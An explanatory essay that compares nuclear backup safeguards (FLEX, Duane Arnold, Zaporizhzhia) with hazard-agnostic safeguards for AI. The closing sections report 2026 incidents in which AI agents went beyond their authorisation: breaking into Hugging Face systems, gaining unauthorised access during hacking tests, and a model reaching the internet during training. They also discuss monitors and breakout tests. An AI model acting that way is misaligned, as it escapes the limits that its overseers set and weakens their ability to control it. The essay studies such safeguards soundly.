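American operators have had planned portable equipment for about a decade but have very little experience of using it in an emergency. Loesch, Sallade and Robertson wrote in an industry conference paper, *Operational Guidance to Improve Industry Benefit of Alternate Equipment and Strategies* (2022), that FLEX equipment was "rarely utilized at the sites". Operators do use it as a precaution. In December 2016 a diesel generator at Palo Verde's unit 3 broke apart during a test. The NRC allowed the reactor to run for up to 62 days while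 the company rebuilt the generator. The company placed portable generators and a pump at the unit in case it lost its other power sources.

Duane Arnold, a single-reactor plant in Iowa, came closer to needing FLEX. Its boiling water reactor was of the same general type as most of the Fukushima units. On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a long line of violent thunderstorms, crossed the plant. According to the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021), winds stayed above 80 mph (129 km/h) for more than 20 minutes, and the peaks may have reached about 130 mph. The storm damaged all six of the plant's sources of grid power.

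A grid disturbance had started both emergency diesel generators 14 minutes before the power failed, so they took over at once. The control rods went in, a steam-driven pump supplied the reactor with water, and grid power returned after about 25 hours. The storm slightly damaged the building holding the FLEX equipment. After the storm passed, the company considered moving the equipment into position in case the diesels failed, but decided against it.

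The one worrying fault was in the water that cools the diesels. Wind had blown debris into it, which completely clogged the strainer serving one diesel and cut the flow to that diesel from 1,100 to 800 gallons a minute. At 22:40 operators opened a bypass, and the diesel ran on unstrained water without trouble. The other diesel's strainer was also filling up, and it reached about three-quarters of the level at which operators would have had to bypass it as well. The plant had only two safety-grade diesels and no neighbouring reactor to borrow power from. The storm that cut the grid therefore also threatened both backups through their cooling water, which is the kind of common-cause failure that FLEX is meant to cover.

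NRC inspectors found that the operators had followed their procedures and that the equipment had worked as expected, with a few exceptions. The Duane Arnold event was a good test of the installed safeguards, and the diesels, the steam-driven pump and the bypass valve all worked. The most it shows about FLEX is that an equipment store can survive a severe windstorm with light damage.

### How the NRC gave credit to equipment nobody used

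The NRC runs a programme that estimates how close real events came to damaging a reactor core. Analysts take a computer model of the plant, mark whatever failed in the event as failed, and assume everything else fails at its usual rate. The model then gives the chance that the same event would damage the core if it happened again. For Duane Arnold, the estimate was 8 in 10,000, which is high for this programme. Without FLEX, it would have been about ten times higher.

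FLEX made that difference only in postulated accidents in which both diesels also failed. The analysts also had to assume how likely people and portable equipment were to fail, so they reran the model with other values.

| Assumption | Chance that the storm leads to core damage |
| --- | --- |
| Best estimate, with portable equipment three times as likely to fail as installed equipment | 1 in 1,250 |
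| No FLEX | 1 in 130 |
| Portable equipment five times as likely to fail | 1 in 1,100 |
| Portable equipment ten times as likely to fail | 1 in 800 |
| People five times more likely to make mistakes with FLEX | 1 in 530 |
| People five times less likely to make mistakes with FLEX | 1 in 1,700 |
| The diesel on unstrained water twice as likely to stop | 1 in 670 |

Even with the pessimistic figure for human error, FLEX cuts the risk by about a factor of four, so the conclusion that it helps is fairly robust within the model. The size of the benefit is much less certain and depends more on how well people perform than on the equipment.

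The model also shows where FLEX doesn't help. The largest contribution, 35% of the total, comes from an accident in which both diesels and both steam-driven pumps fail and nobody restores AC power within 30 minutes, which is too soon for portable equipment to help. Another 7.5% comes from cases in which crews fail to declare an extended blackout and so never start the FLEX plan, and 9.5% from cases in which the FLEX generators don't work.

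Several assumptions favour FLEX. The standard model counted the core as damaged unless AC power returned within 72 hours, even if FLEX was working. The analysts removed this condition because they saw no clear basis for it, and putting it back raises the estimated risk by about a third. They also assumed FLEX could work when only the larger of the two steam-driven pumps was available, although the industry's calculations had focused on the smaller one. Without that assumption, the estimated risk more than doubles.

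In a follow-up described in the NRC's *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights*, the staff modelled a similar storm at eight other plants of various designs. The NRC later told the industry that FLEX had "demonstrated a significant safety benefit" for such events. The benefit is plausible, but calculations about equipment that was not used do not demonstrate it.

### How often the machines and the crews fail

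The NRC's best figures for the machines come from the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, an industry body that collected data on FLEX hardware. Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the resulting estimates for the NRC and compared them with the rates for permanently installed equipment:

- portable diesel generators were 3 to 10 times as likely not to start, and 2 to 5 times as likely to stop while running
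- portable engine-driven pumps were at least 8 times as likely not to start, and at least 6 times as likely to stop.

These figures are preliminary, but they are the only ones in the NRC's analysis of FLEX based on records of real equipment. Operators have rarely used the equipment in emergencies, so the records must come mainly from tests and maintenance. A generator that starts after a routine check may do worse after an earthquake has shaken it, and the data can't show how much worse.

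The higher failure rates matter less than they seem to, because each site keeps a spare set. Suppose an installed generator fails to start once in 300 attempts. A portable one would then fail once in 30 to 100 attempts, and two would both fail once in 900 to 10,000, provided nothing affects both at once. In the NRC's model, operators have a 1 in 100 chance of failing to declare an extended blackout in time, so that error may be more likely than both generators failing. This is a reason to spend money on training before buying another spare.

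Nobody has comparable records of how crews perform. The Duane Arnold analysts used placeholder error rates that the model's developers had judged reasonable, and they expected later work to raise some and lower others. The NRC has also used expert elicitation, in which a panel of specialists breaks tasks such as shedding load or connecting a generater into steps and estimates how often a crew would fail at each in a given scenario. The specialists know how plants work and where people tend to make mistakes, but they have never seen a crew set up FLEX after a real disaster, so their estimates are still judgments even if they agree.

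In *Application of Phoenix Human Reliability Analysis Methodology to Model External Operation*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2025) modelled how a crew would bring up vehicles carrying generators during a blackout caused by an earthquake. They used event sequence diagrams and fault trees to set out the ways the crew could fail. They then adjusted the error rates for conditions such as a blocked road, using a Bayesian network, which links probabilities so that a change in one alters the others. The analysis covers a single case study. It can show an operator which condition matters most, but someone still has to supply the probabilities, and there are few real events to check them against.

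Drills could provide better data. They give real times for finding keys, driving the truck and coupling the hose, but usually with clear roads and a crew that knows it is an exercise. American operators need to hold one only every eight years, so the data accumulate slowly. Portable equipment would get more use if plants brought it out when an ordinary pump or generator was down for repair, as Loesch and colleagues propose. They sensibly require that the work follow written instructions, need no diagnosis or repair, and fit into the time available. If this use leaves too little equipment for an extended blackout, the plant must have instructions for getting the equipment back.

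Regular use would give crews practice and uncover machines that don't start. The same guidance is also meant to keep the equipment out of the scope of the NRC's maintenance rule, which requires operators to monitor whether equipment works. The industry reasonably worries that extra duties would discourage plants from using FLEX at all. But the portable machines fail several times as often as the installed ones, so it is hard to justify monitoring them less closely.

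### Twenty-eight losses of grid power at Zaporizhzhia

The Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, has six pressurised water reactors. Russian forces have occupied it since March 2022, and it lies on the front line. Neither the European stress tests nor FLEX covers deliberate attack. The plant had ten lines to the grid before the war, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Zaporizhzhia NPP still without back up power*, but from late March 2026 it depended on one.

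By the end of November 2026, the plant had lost all grid power 28 times, 16 of them in 2026.

| Loss | Start | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | 23 September 2025 | 30 days |
| 11th | 6 December 2025 | 29 minutes |
| 12th | 13 December 2025 | More than 2 hours |
| 26th | 20 August 2026 | About 18 days |
| 27th | 8 November 2026 | More than 12 hours |
| 28th | 25 November 2026 | Not over at the start of December |

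Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant ran on its own emergency diesel generators throughout the 30-day outage. Operators alternated them so that they could service them, with another 13 on standby, according to Power Technology, and the IAEA's team at the site saw no rise in coolant temperatures. On 1 October 2025, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, concluded that the diesels had reliably supplied the power needed to cool the fuel, according to UN News' *Ukraine* (2025). AFP's *Major outage ended at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2025) reported that the outage ended on 23 October, after repairs during a local ceasefire.

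European operators had to show they could manage for 72 hours without heavy equipment from outside. The outage lasted ten times as long. The plant got through it because its installed equipment was highly redundant, with about 20 large diesel generators for six reactors, and because fuel deliveries continued.

The plant also had six mobile diesel generators that it acquired after Fukushima, according to the IAEA's *Update 282* (2025). Four were connected to reactor units, and the plant was using two off site. Three newer ones were not yet connected. During the long outage, UN News (2025) described the mobile generators as a reserve for a complete blackout, in which the fuel could still melt. So far the fixed diesels have prevented a complete blackout, and the reserve remains largely untested.

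Zaporizhzhia's 28 losses of grid power without a blackout are a good record, but they are limited evidence that the diesels are reliable. If the diesels had a 10% chance of failing together each time, the plant would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through all 28. The losses also show the limits of frequency estimates. An American plant typically loses grid power once in several decades of operation, whereas Zaporizhzhia has averaged about six losses a year since the war began, a rate that no one could have estimated from earlier grid failures.

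The diesels have had minor faults. On 5 December 2025, IAEA staff watching a test briefly saw flames come out of an exhaust chimney, according to the OECD NEA's *Ukraine*, a running log of events at the country's plants. At 03:21 the next morning the plant lost the grid again, and the diesels had to supply all six reactors.

### What the long shutdown is worth

None of the six reactors has produced electricity since September 2022, and the last went into cold shutdown in April 2024. Each produces about 3,000 MW of heat at full power, like the reactor in the earlier Way–Wigner example, which gives off 13 MW one day after shutdown. After four years, the formula gives between 0.2 and 0.5 MW, depending on how long the fuel had been in use, though it is only approximate over such a long time. Boiling off roughly 7 to 17 tonnes of water a day would remove that heat, compared with hundreds of tonnes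 a day just after shutdown.

The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, estimates in *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026) that an accident would take about three weeks to develop if the plant lost all power. Water in the fuel pools would slowly boil away until it no longer covered the fuel. In the European stress tests, a large pressurised water reactor at power had about 1 to 4 hours in a blackout without countermeasures, so the shutdown has multiplied the time available by more than a hundred.

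Zaporizhzhia is evidence that shutting down early is one of the strongest safeguards an operator has against a danger it can't predict, not proof that a nuclear plant can stay safe throughout a war. The operator does not need to know what will go wrong, and the benefit grows every month after shutdown. But shutting down means giving up the plant's entire output, which helps explain why operators rarely do it as a precaution.

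### The loss of the Kakhovka reservoir

On 6 June 2023 the Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro was destroyed. Ukraine and many outside analysts blame Russia, which denies responsibility. The reservoir behind the dam had supplied the cooling pond at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, so the plant lost its main source of water within days.

The pond did not drain, because dykes separate it from the reservoir. The plant also has sprinkler ponds, smaller basins in which water cools by being sprayed into the air. Workers drilled 11 wells to keep these full of groundwater, and *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) still listed the wells among the plant's sources of cooling water in September 2026. The stress tests had led several European operators to plan new heat sinks of this sort. The plant had little choice about when to build its wells, and it managed because the reactors were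 cold. One of these reactors at full power must shed about 2,000 MW of waste heat, far more than 11 wells could handle.

The stress tests' question about losing the main heat sink was the right one for Kakhovka, but analysts usually treat such a loss as a single event, and here the water supply has been uncertain for years. In 2025 the IAEA's *Update 311* said its team could not get access to a newly built dam it needed to see to assess the plant's cooling water. Ukrainian military intelligence put the pond at 12.27 m in late 2026, against a required minimum of 15 m, according to UA.News' *Russia has proposed a ceasefire on one of the fronts*. That figure comes from one side in the war, and a low pond is less urgent when the reactors are cold.

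### Diesel fuel on a front line

At Zaporizhzhia the weakest link has been supply from outside, on which FLEX also relies in its third phase.

When the grid failed on 20 August 2026, the diesels started automatically and the plant kept seven of them running. Its depot had last received fuel in March, and fighting had delayed a delivery due in May. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the plant had therefore started raising the water level in all six fuel pools, so that the water would take longer to boil if the diesels stopped. This was cheap and would help whatever the cause of the power loss.

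By 28 August the site had about ten days of diesel left, the minimum its regulations require, and Grossi warned of a station blackout within roughly that time. IAEA staff watched tankers bring several dozen tonnes of diesel from two places nearby, partly to reassure both sides that it was safe to let them through. Meanwhile, according to Nuclear Engineering International, drones had injured two workers near the cooling pond and reportedly hit part of the sprinkler system. The plant later ran its cooling pumps only intermittently to save fuel. Grid power returned on 7 September, after another ceasefire let crews clear mines and repair the line, according to *Grossi Thanks Russia, Ukraine for Ceasefire to Repair ZNPP Power Supply* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cited the IAEA.

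Soldiers, unlike a storm, can undo repairs. A backup transformer near the plant was repaired during one ceasefire and destroyed in further fighting, according to UNIAN's *Russia has proposed a local ceasefire around the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. No stock of portable pumps would have solved this. The outages ended because the IAEA got two armies to stop shooting at a particular stretch of line.

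The Zaporizhzhia plant lost grid power again at 05:28 on 25 November 2026. Four of its 19 diesel generators started, and operators soon stopped two of them to save fuel. They also turned off the site's heating, although it was around freezing. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), the plant had switched off the heat removal pumps at all six reactors and was cooling only the fuel pools at units 1 and 6. Coolant temperatures were within limits but rising, so operators would have to restart pumps from time to time. The IAEA estimated that with these measures the diesel would last more than ten days. It was trying to arrange its ninth local ceasefire. The plant was still running on diesel at the start of December, when Russia proposed a ceasefire to begin on the 5th.

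## The case for hazard-agnostic safeguards in AI

The diesel generators at Zaporizhzhia have kept the fuel cool during a war that the plant's designers did not plan for, because they supply power no matter what cut the grid lines. Some researchers want AI developers to have safeguards that work the same way. A company that can withdraw a faulty AI model within an hour can do so whether the fault came from bad training data, an attacker or a mechanism that nobody has described. Developers now manage their most serious risks mainly by working from lists of specific hazards.

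### The named risks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part on the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must always assess the four risks in the table. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

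Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets four thresholds in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). These are levels of capability or use at which a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also organise their frameworks around named categories of dangerous capability.

| Risk | EU Code | Anthropic's policy, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, with radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons |
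| Loss of control over a model | Yes | Partly, as sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily |
| Large-scale cyber attacks | Yes | No threshold |
| Manipulation of large populations or powerful people | Yes | No threshold |
| AI that automates research | Only as a possible source of other risks | Yes |

These lists work much like a design basis. For each item, the company tests what the model can do, decides whether the result is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not. Listed risks get tests, money and staff, while other risks may get none. The two lists also differ. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber attacks, which the EU's drafters thought serious enough to include among their four risks. Anthropic's other rules partly cover cyber attacks, but a well-known risk can still be missing from a company's main list.

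New capabilities make AI hazards harder to foresee. Engineers design a reactor to do one thing, whereas developers train a general-purpose model first and discover some of its abilities afterwards. Customers then connect it to other software and use it in ways the developer didn't test.

### What the frameworks say about other risks

In addition to its four risks, the Code requires companies to draw up their own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using evidence such as past incidents and near misses. Companies can then leave out any that are not systemic. To count as systemic, a risk on the list must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

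Companies must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour in their models. However, the Code makes these tests part of assessing a risk the company has already identified. Testers studying cyber attacks may well find a surprising way to attack a bank, but they are less likely to find a kind of harm unrelated to hacking.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must repeat the assessment until every identified risk is acceptable. This demanding rule can't apply to a risk that nobody has identified. The required safety margin has a similar limit. It allows for tests that underestimate a model's abilities and for people who get round the safeguards, so it helps most when a company has identified the right risk but misjudged its size.

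Anthropic says its policy "is not designed to be comprehensive". It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explain how it chose which threats to assess. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company clarified in April that it may pause whenever it thinks appropriate. This lets it respond to an unlisted risk but doesn't require it to. A May revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but the history doesn't mention any added thresholds.

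Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separately concludes that severe and pervasive "unknown" misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers neither intended nor noticed, is very unlikely. This is a known kind of hazard, and the uncertainty is about whether a particular model has it, much as a pipe may have an undiscovered crack.

The report also claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient", which is rather like claiming that a design basis is complete. One limitation it lists is that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Such a change would be a cliff-edge effect, and the possibility of one is a good reason to have safeguards that would still work if the threat modeling were wrong.

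### Managing risk without a complete list

The most direct attempt to bring nuclear methods to AI comes from Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*. They write about systems built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They begin with the standard formula for risk:

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

Each term in the sum represents one hazard, where f is its yearly frequency and c is the harm it does when it happens. The sum is useful if the list of hazards is nearly complete and the frequencies are roughly right. Leaving a hazard off the list makes the total too low. Gutfraind and Bier think complete lists are impractical for LLM systems because the systems are new and complicated, and attackers adapt to defences.

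One proposal is for developers to borrow from a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that engineers, doctors, soldiers and others use when they can't estimate probabilities. Some make a system sturdier than it needs to be, or divide it up so that damage can't spread. Others help people detect trouble and respond quickly.

The evidence for the catalogue is thin. Gutfraind and a colleague searched it for ways to reduce one working system's false answers. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and another 31% were already in use or had come up before. So the catalogue is probably a good checklist, but Gutfraind and Bier do not report whether the new ideas made the system more accurate, and the exercise did not cover security against attackers. They also accept that overlapping safety systems add cost and can create new ways to fail, as at Three Mile Island,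 and that using probabilities may be more cost-effective once there is enough data.

Whether a general safeguard is better value than a specific one depends on how much risk comes from unlisted hazards. Suppose the listed hazards carry a total risk L and the unlisted ones U. A specific safeguard that removes 80% of the listed risk reduces total risk by 0.8L. A general safeguard that costs the same and removes half of all the risk reduces it by 0.5(L + U). The general safeguard is therefore better value if U is greater than 0.6L. Nobody can measure U, and much of the disagreement about hazard-agnostic safeguards is about its size.

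### Emergency planning and resilience

Other researchers want governments as well as developers to prepare. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues argued that the US government should plan for AI emergencies using lessons from fields such as counterterrorism, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. Their three scenarios were loss of control, theft of a powerful model and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. Although this planning starts from a list of named risks, a government that knows whom to call and what it can order a company to do would be better prepared for other emergencies too.

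Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued for societal resilience in the same year, calling it societal adaptation. They argued that controlling which AI systems people build and use becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced ones, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They concluded that society should also reduce the harm an AI capability does once it has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Their evidence is a set of worked examples. Of the three responses, repair depends least on the cause of the harm, since a hospital restores its records from backups in much the same way after an attack as after a software fault.

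*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature covers the early history of the bomb, international security or international institutions. Works on domestic safety regulation are newer and fairly optimistic. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ substantially, because learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also informative.

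### Liability as a way to find hazards

A regulator can only write rules about hazards it has thought of, but a company that must pay for whatever harm it causes has a reason to look for hazards the regulator missed. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use nuclear power as one of their models for AI. They point out that nuclear operators are liable for harm done by other people if the operators' own security was inadequate, and suggest that AI developers should likewise be responsible for misuse of their systems.

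In an American case from 1932, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. A court can therefore decide after an accident that a company should have taken a precaution that no rule required.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that a US federal body could certify AI developers that document their risks and decisions well, with limited liability as the reward. Their precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it. They admit that the cap does not limit the harm an accident can do. Their best evidence on incentives is research with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability.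 That research was about nuclear security, so it supports the AI proposal only indirectly.

Fukushima complicates this argument. Kierans and colleagues blame the accident partly on Japanese officials and companies overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge", such as TEPCO's estimate of a 15 m wave. But TEPCO took no interim measures even though Japanese law already gave it unlimited liability for nuclear damage. The damage then far exceeded what TEPCO could pay, and the government had to rescue it. Liability probably works better for moderate harms that a company expects to survive and pay for. For the largest harms, compulsory insurance may be more useful, because an insurer has its own reasons to ask about estimates like TEPCO's.

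### Eight candidate safeguards

AI has no agreed counterpart to controlling the chain reaction, cooling the fuel and containing radioactive material. The safeguards below mostly help people stop a system, limit what it can reach, see what it is doing, and carry on without it.

Being able to halt training or withdraw a model is a safeguard because it lets people stop the model. Under the Code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and must otherwise restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's own enforcement, which can include recalls, was to begin on 2 August 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required,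 to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". A developer can do this without a diagnosis, just as operators can shut down a reactor before they know what is wrong with it. The safeguard fails once the company has published the model's parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone may then have a copy.

Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before anyone notices it. A company might start with vetted users and add more as monitoring results come in. If 10,000 people use a model without harm, the 3/N rule that applies to reactor accidents gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the chance of harm per user. Releasing the model to 100 million people at once could then still harm as many as 30,000. An intermediate stage of a million users, also without harm, would lower the bound a hundredfold. The arithmetic is the same for any fault, but it assumes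 that early users resemble later ones.

Limits on permissions do the job of a reactor's containment. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can't delete a customer's files if it has no permission to delete anything, whether it misunderstood an instruction or an attacker took it over. Anthropic expects that developers will need restrictions and internal barriers of this kind as their own systems become capable of sabotage. But customers usually want agents for what they can do, so each limit makes the product less useful.

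Monitoring of effects lets people see that something is wrong. Filters that look for known attacks depend on a list, but a sudden rise in deleted files is worth investigating whatever caused it. American reactor operators learned to work from symptoms like this after Three Mile Island. The Code suggests collecting users' complaints, offering anonymous reporting channels and watching public forums and known malware. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to keep logs of all its critical development work and have AI systems search them for problems. Its new usage rules, announced in October 2026, require a qualified person to watch AI agents that operate hardware and stop them if necessary, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*

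Rolling back an update restores a version that people already know. Gutfraind and Bier's catalogue includes running the old and new versions side by side so that the old one can take over. Switching back should remove any fault that came in with the update, even if the engineers never find it. It can't remove a fault that the old version also had, or undo what the new version has already done.

Incident reporting lets regulators and other companies see a problem that one company has met. Under the Code, a company must send a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

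- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights.

The deadlines depend on the harm done, so they cover causes that nobody foresaw. The company can send its first report before it finishes analyzing the root cause, and leave that analysis for the final report, due within 60 days after it resolves the incident. Some of the work Hatz reviewed also recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they will report, as a lesson from nuclear power and aviation. Both ideas work only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to the model.

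Rehearsing the response makes the other safeguards work in time. A reactor crew that never declares an extended blackout never uses its portable equipment, and an AI company could make an equivalent mistake by continuing to investigate while the model stayed online. Anthropic published plans in 2024 for a rapid response to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A hazard-agnostic drill would instead tell staff only that a model was doing harm, without giving the cause, and they would have to find whoever has the authority to withdraw the model and have it withdrawn.

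Backups, a second supplier or staff who can still do the work by hand could let other people carry on when an AI developer can't help. This outside capacity to recover corresponds to the two American response centres that send pumps to nuclear plants, and it would help even if the developer went bankrupt. It is also one of the few safeguards left once a dangerous model has spread beyond its developer's control. Hospitals and banks would have to pay for most of it themselves, and spare capacity seems wasteful until they need it.

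### What an AI stress test might ask

The Code already contains a small part of a stress test. Before releasing a model, a company has to tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, and under what reasonably foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. ENSREG's specification for nuclear plants went further by requiring operators to assume that their protections failed, even if they could foresee no reason for the failure.

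The following test is an illustration on the European pattern. A company would answer four questions:

1. How far could the company have underestimated the model's abilities before its safeguards became inadequate, and which safeguard would fail first?
2. If the safeguards failed one after another, whatever the cause, how much harm would the model do before anyone noticed?
3. If the company had to withdraw the model everywhere at once, how long would that take, and how long could customers manage without it?
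4. If the company could no longer stop the model, who else could limit the damage, and with what?

An imaginary company runs an AI agent that handles orders and stock records for other businesses, completing 500,000 tasks a day. For the second question, the company assumes that an update makes the agent corrupt the records in 1 task out of 10,000, or 50 a day, and that the automatic checks miss the errors. Staff review a random 1% of tasks and recognise a corrupted record half the time.

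Each corrupted task therefore has a 1 in 200 chance of revealing the fault. On average, the staff notice after four days, when 200 tasks have gone wrong. If the fault were a tenth as common, they would take 40 days to notice, but the average would still be 200 tasks. Like a reactor's decay heat, this number doesn't depend on what started the trouble. This assumes that the faults are independent and that whatever broke the agent didn't also break the review process.

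This example has a cliff edge because the customers keep their backups for only seven days. If the staff take longer than that to find the fault, some records are lost for good. The staff detect the fault at an average rate of 50/200, or 0.25 a day, so the chance that they still haven't found it after t days is e^(−0.25t).

| Case | Chance that the staff need more time than the backups allow |
| --- | --- |
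| As described | 17% |
| Staff review 2% of tasks | 3% |
| Customers keep backups for 14 days | 3% |
| The fault is ten times rarer | 84% |

Doubling the reviews and doubling the life of the backups are equally effective here, so the company can choose the cheaper one. Restoring the old version in one hour instead of eight would help much less, preventing about 15 corrupted tasks, compared with the 200 that happen before anybody notices the fault. An operator who looks only at daily damage would miss that the rare fault, though it does less damage each day, is much more likely to outlast the backups.

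For the third question, the company assumes that the old version also fails and that the company has to withdraw the agent. One customer is a wholesaler that supplies pharmacies. Its clerks can process 40% of normal orders by hand, and the pharmacies hold three days' stock. That stock would shrink by 0.6 of a day's supply each day and run out after five days, so the wholesaler would need another system by then. If it trained enough clerks to process 70% of orders, it would have ten days.

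## Do the conditions that make FLEX work hold for AI?

The imaginary order agent is an easy case. Its faults come at a steady rate, it doesn't react to the checks, and its developer can switch it off. FLEX relies on similar conditions. Engineers know which functions to protect and how much cooling the fuel will need. Crews usually have hours to act, storms don't respond to the plan, and everybody agrees on what a safe reactor looks like. The more of these conditions hold for the most capable AI systems, the better a developer can prepare for failures nobody has described.

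The year 2026 provided some real evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work after their own agents went beyond what they had authorised.

### What the two companies stopped

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In September, an OpenAI research model reached the internet during training, when it should have had no connection.

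The table shows the main pauses, based on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success.

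| Company | What it stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, from July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reach the internet | Varied; many runs were still paused on 18 August | Each run had to meet stricter rules on isolation |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger barriers and wider monitoring |
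| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Repairs to weaknesses that its own agents found when told to break out |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | Testers had to follow a set of precautions |
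| Anthropic, summer | Its own hacking tests | Briefly | A monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, and longer for some | A similar monitor, plus a manual review of some tasks |

The pauses resemble FLEX in that each company acted because it had lost the ability to keep agents within their limits, without first establishing the cause. OpenAI described its first pause on 18 August, before it had published its technical report on the incident, and Anthropic restarted most of its work before finishing its inquiry.

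The conditions for resuming were mostly about barriers and monitors. These are sensible because engineers can test a barrier, but a company can meet them without knowing why the models behaved as they did. In a later assessment, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning of the model that worried it most. Its tests before release had not led it to expect misconduct this serious.

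OpenAI's August conditions also proved too weak. The September incident came about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run. OpenAI noticed it quickly this time because a monitor watching the model raised the alarm, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

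A company that pauses also gives its competitors time to advance. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that rivals would carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later complained that it had borne the burden of its September pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported. OpenAI proposed common standards but left open who would enforce them. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, though it said the delay was unrelated to any incident.

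### Does AI have a short list of functions to protect?

A reactor has three safety functions, and OpenAI lists three safeguards for AI: monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment to make it less likely, and security measures to limit what a system can reach. Anthropic relies on much the same safeguards. This is the best evidence that AI has an equivalent list. The argument for it is that an agent without access to a hospital's computers can't damage them, whatever it is trying to do.

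But AI can cause harm even while all of these safeguards are working. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a program that American health-care providers used to choose patients for extra care. It used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. Less money goes to Black patients than to white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program systematically underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers had been concerned about bias, but did not see that this measure would cause it.

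A monitor looking for unauthorised behaviour would have found nothing, since the program did what its developers had designed it to do. Kroll and colleagues take a lesson from safety engineering, that accidents can happen even when no component fails. The reactor's list covers almost every way a plant can harm the public, whereas a list for AI covers systems that exceed their limits but not the harm they do within them.

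### Can anyone predict the demand?

Some of the demand on an AI developer is predictable, like a reactor's decay heat. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers, though this varies a lot between tasks. If OpenAI doubles the number of agents, it can expect to need about twice as much monitoring. A developer can also cap an agent's actions per hour, which limits the damage from any fault. Once the model stops, it does no further damage of its own, whereas reactor fuel goes on producing heat for years.

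Nobody can predict well how capable the next model will be, or how hard it will be to supervise. OpenAI had already built Astra, its most capable model at the time, when it realised on 7 August that the model might have reached the highest level on its scale of hacking ability. It confirmed this on 1 September. A utility, by contrast, knows a reactor's power before starting it.

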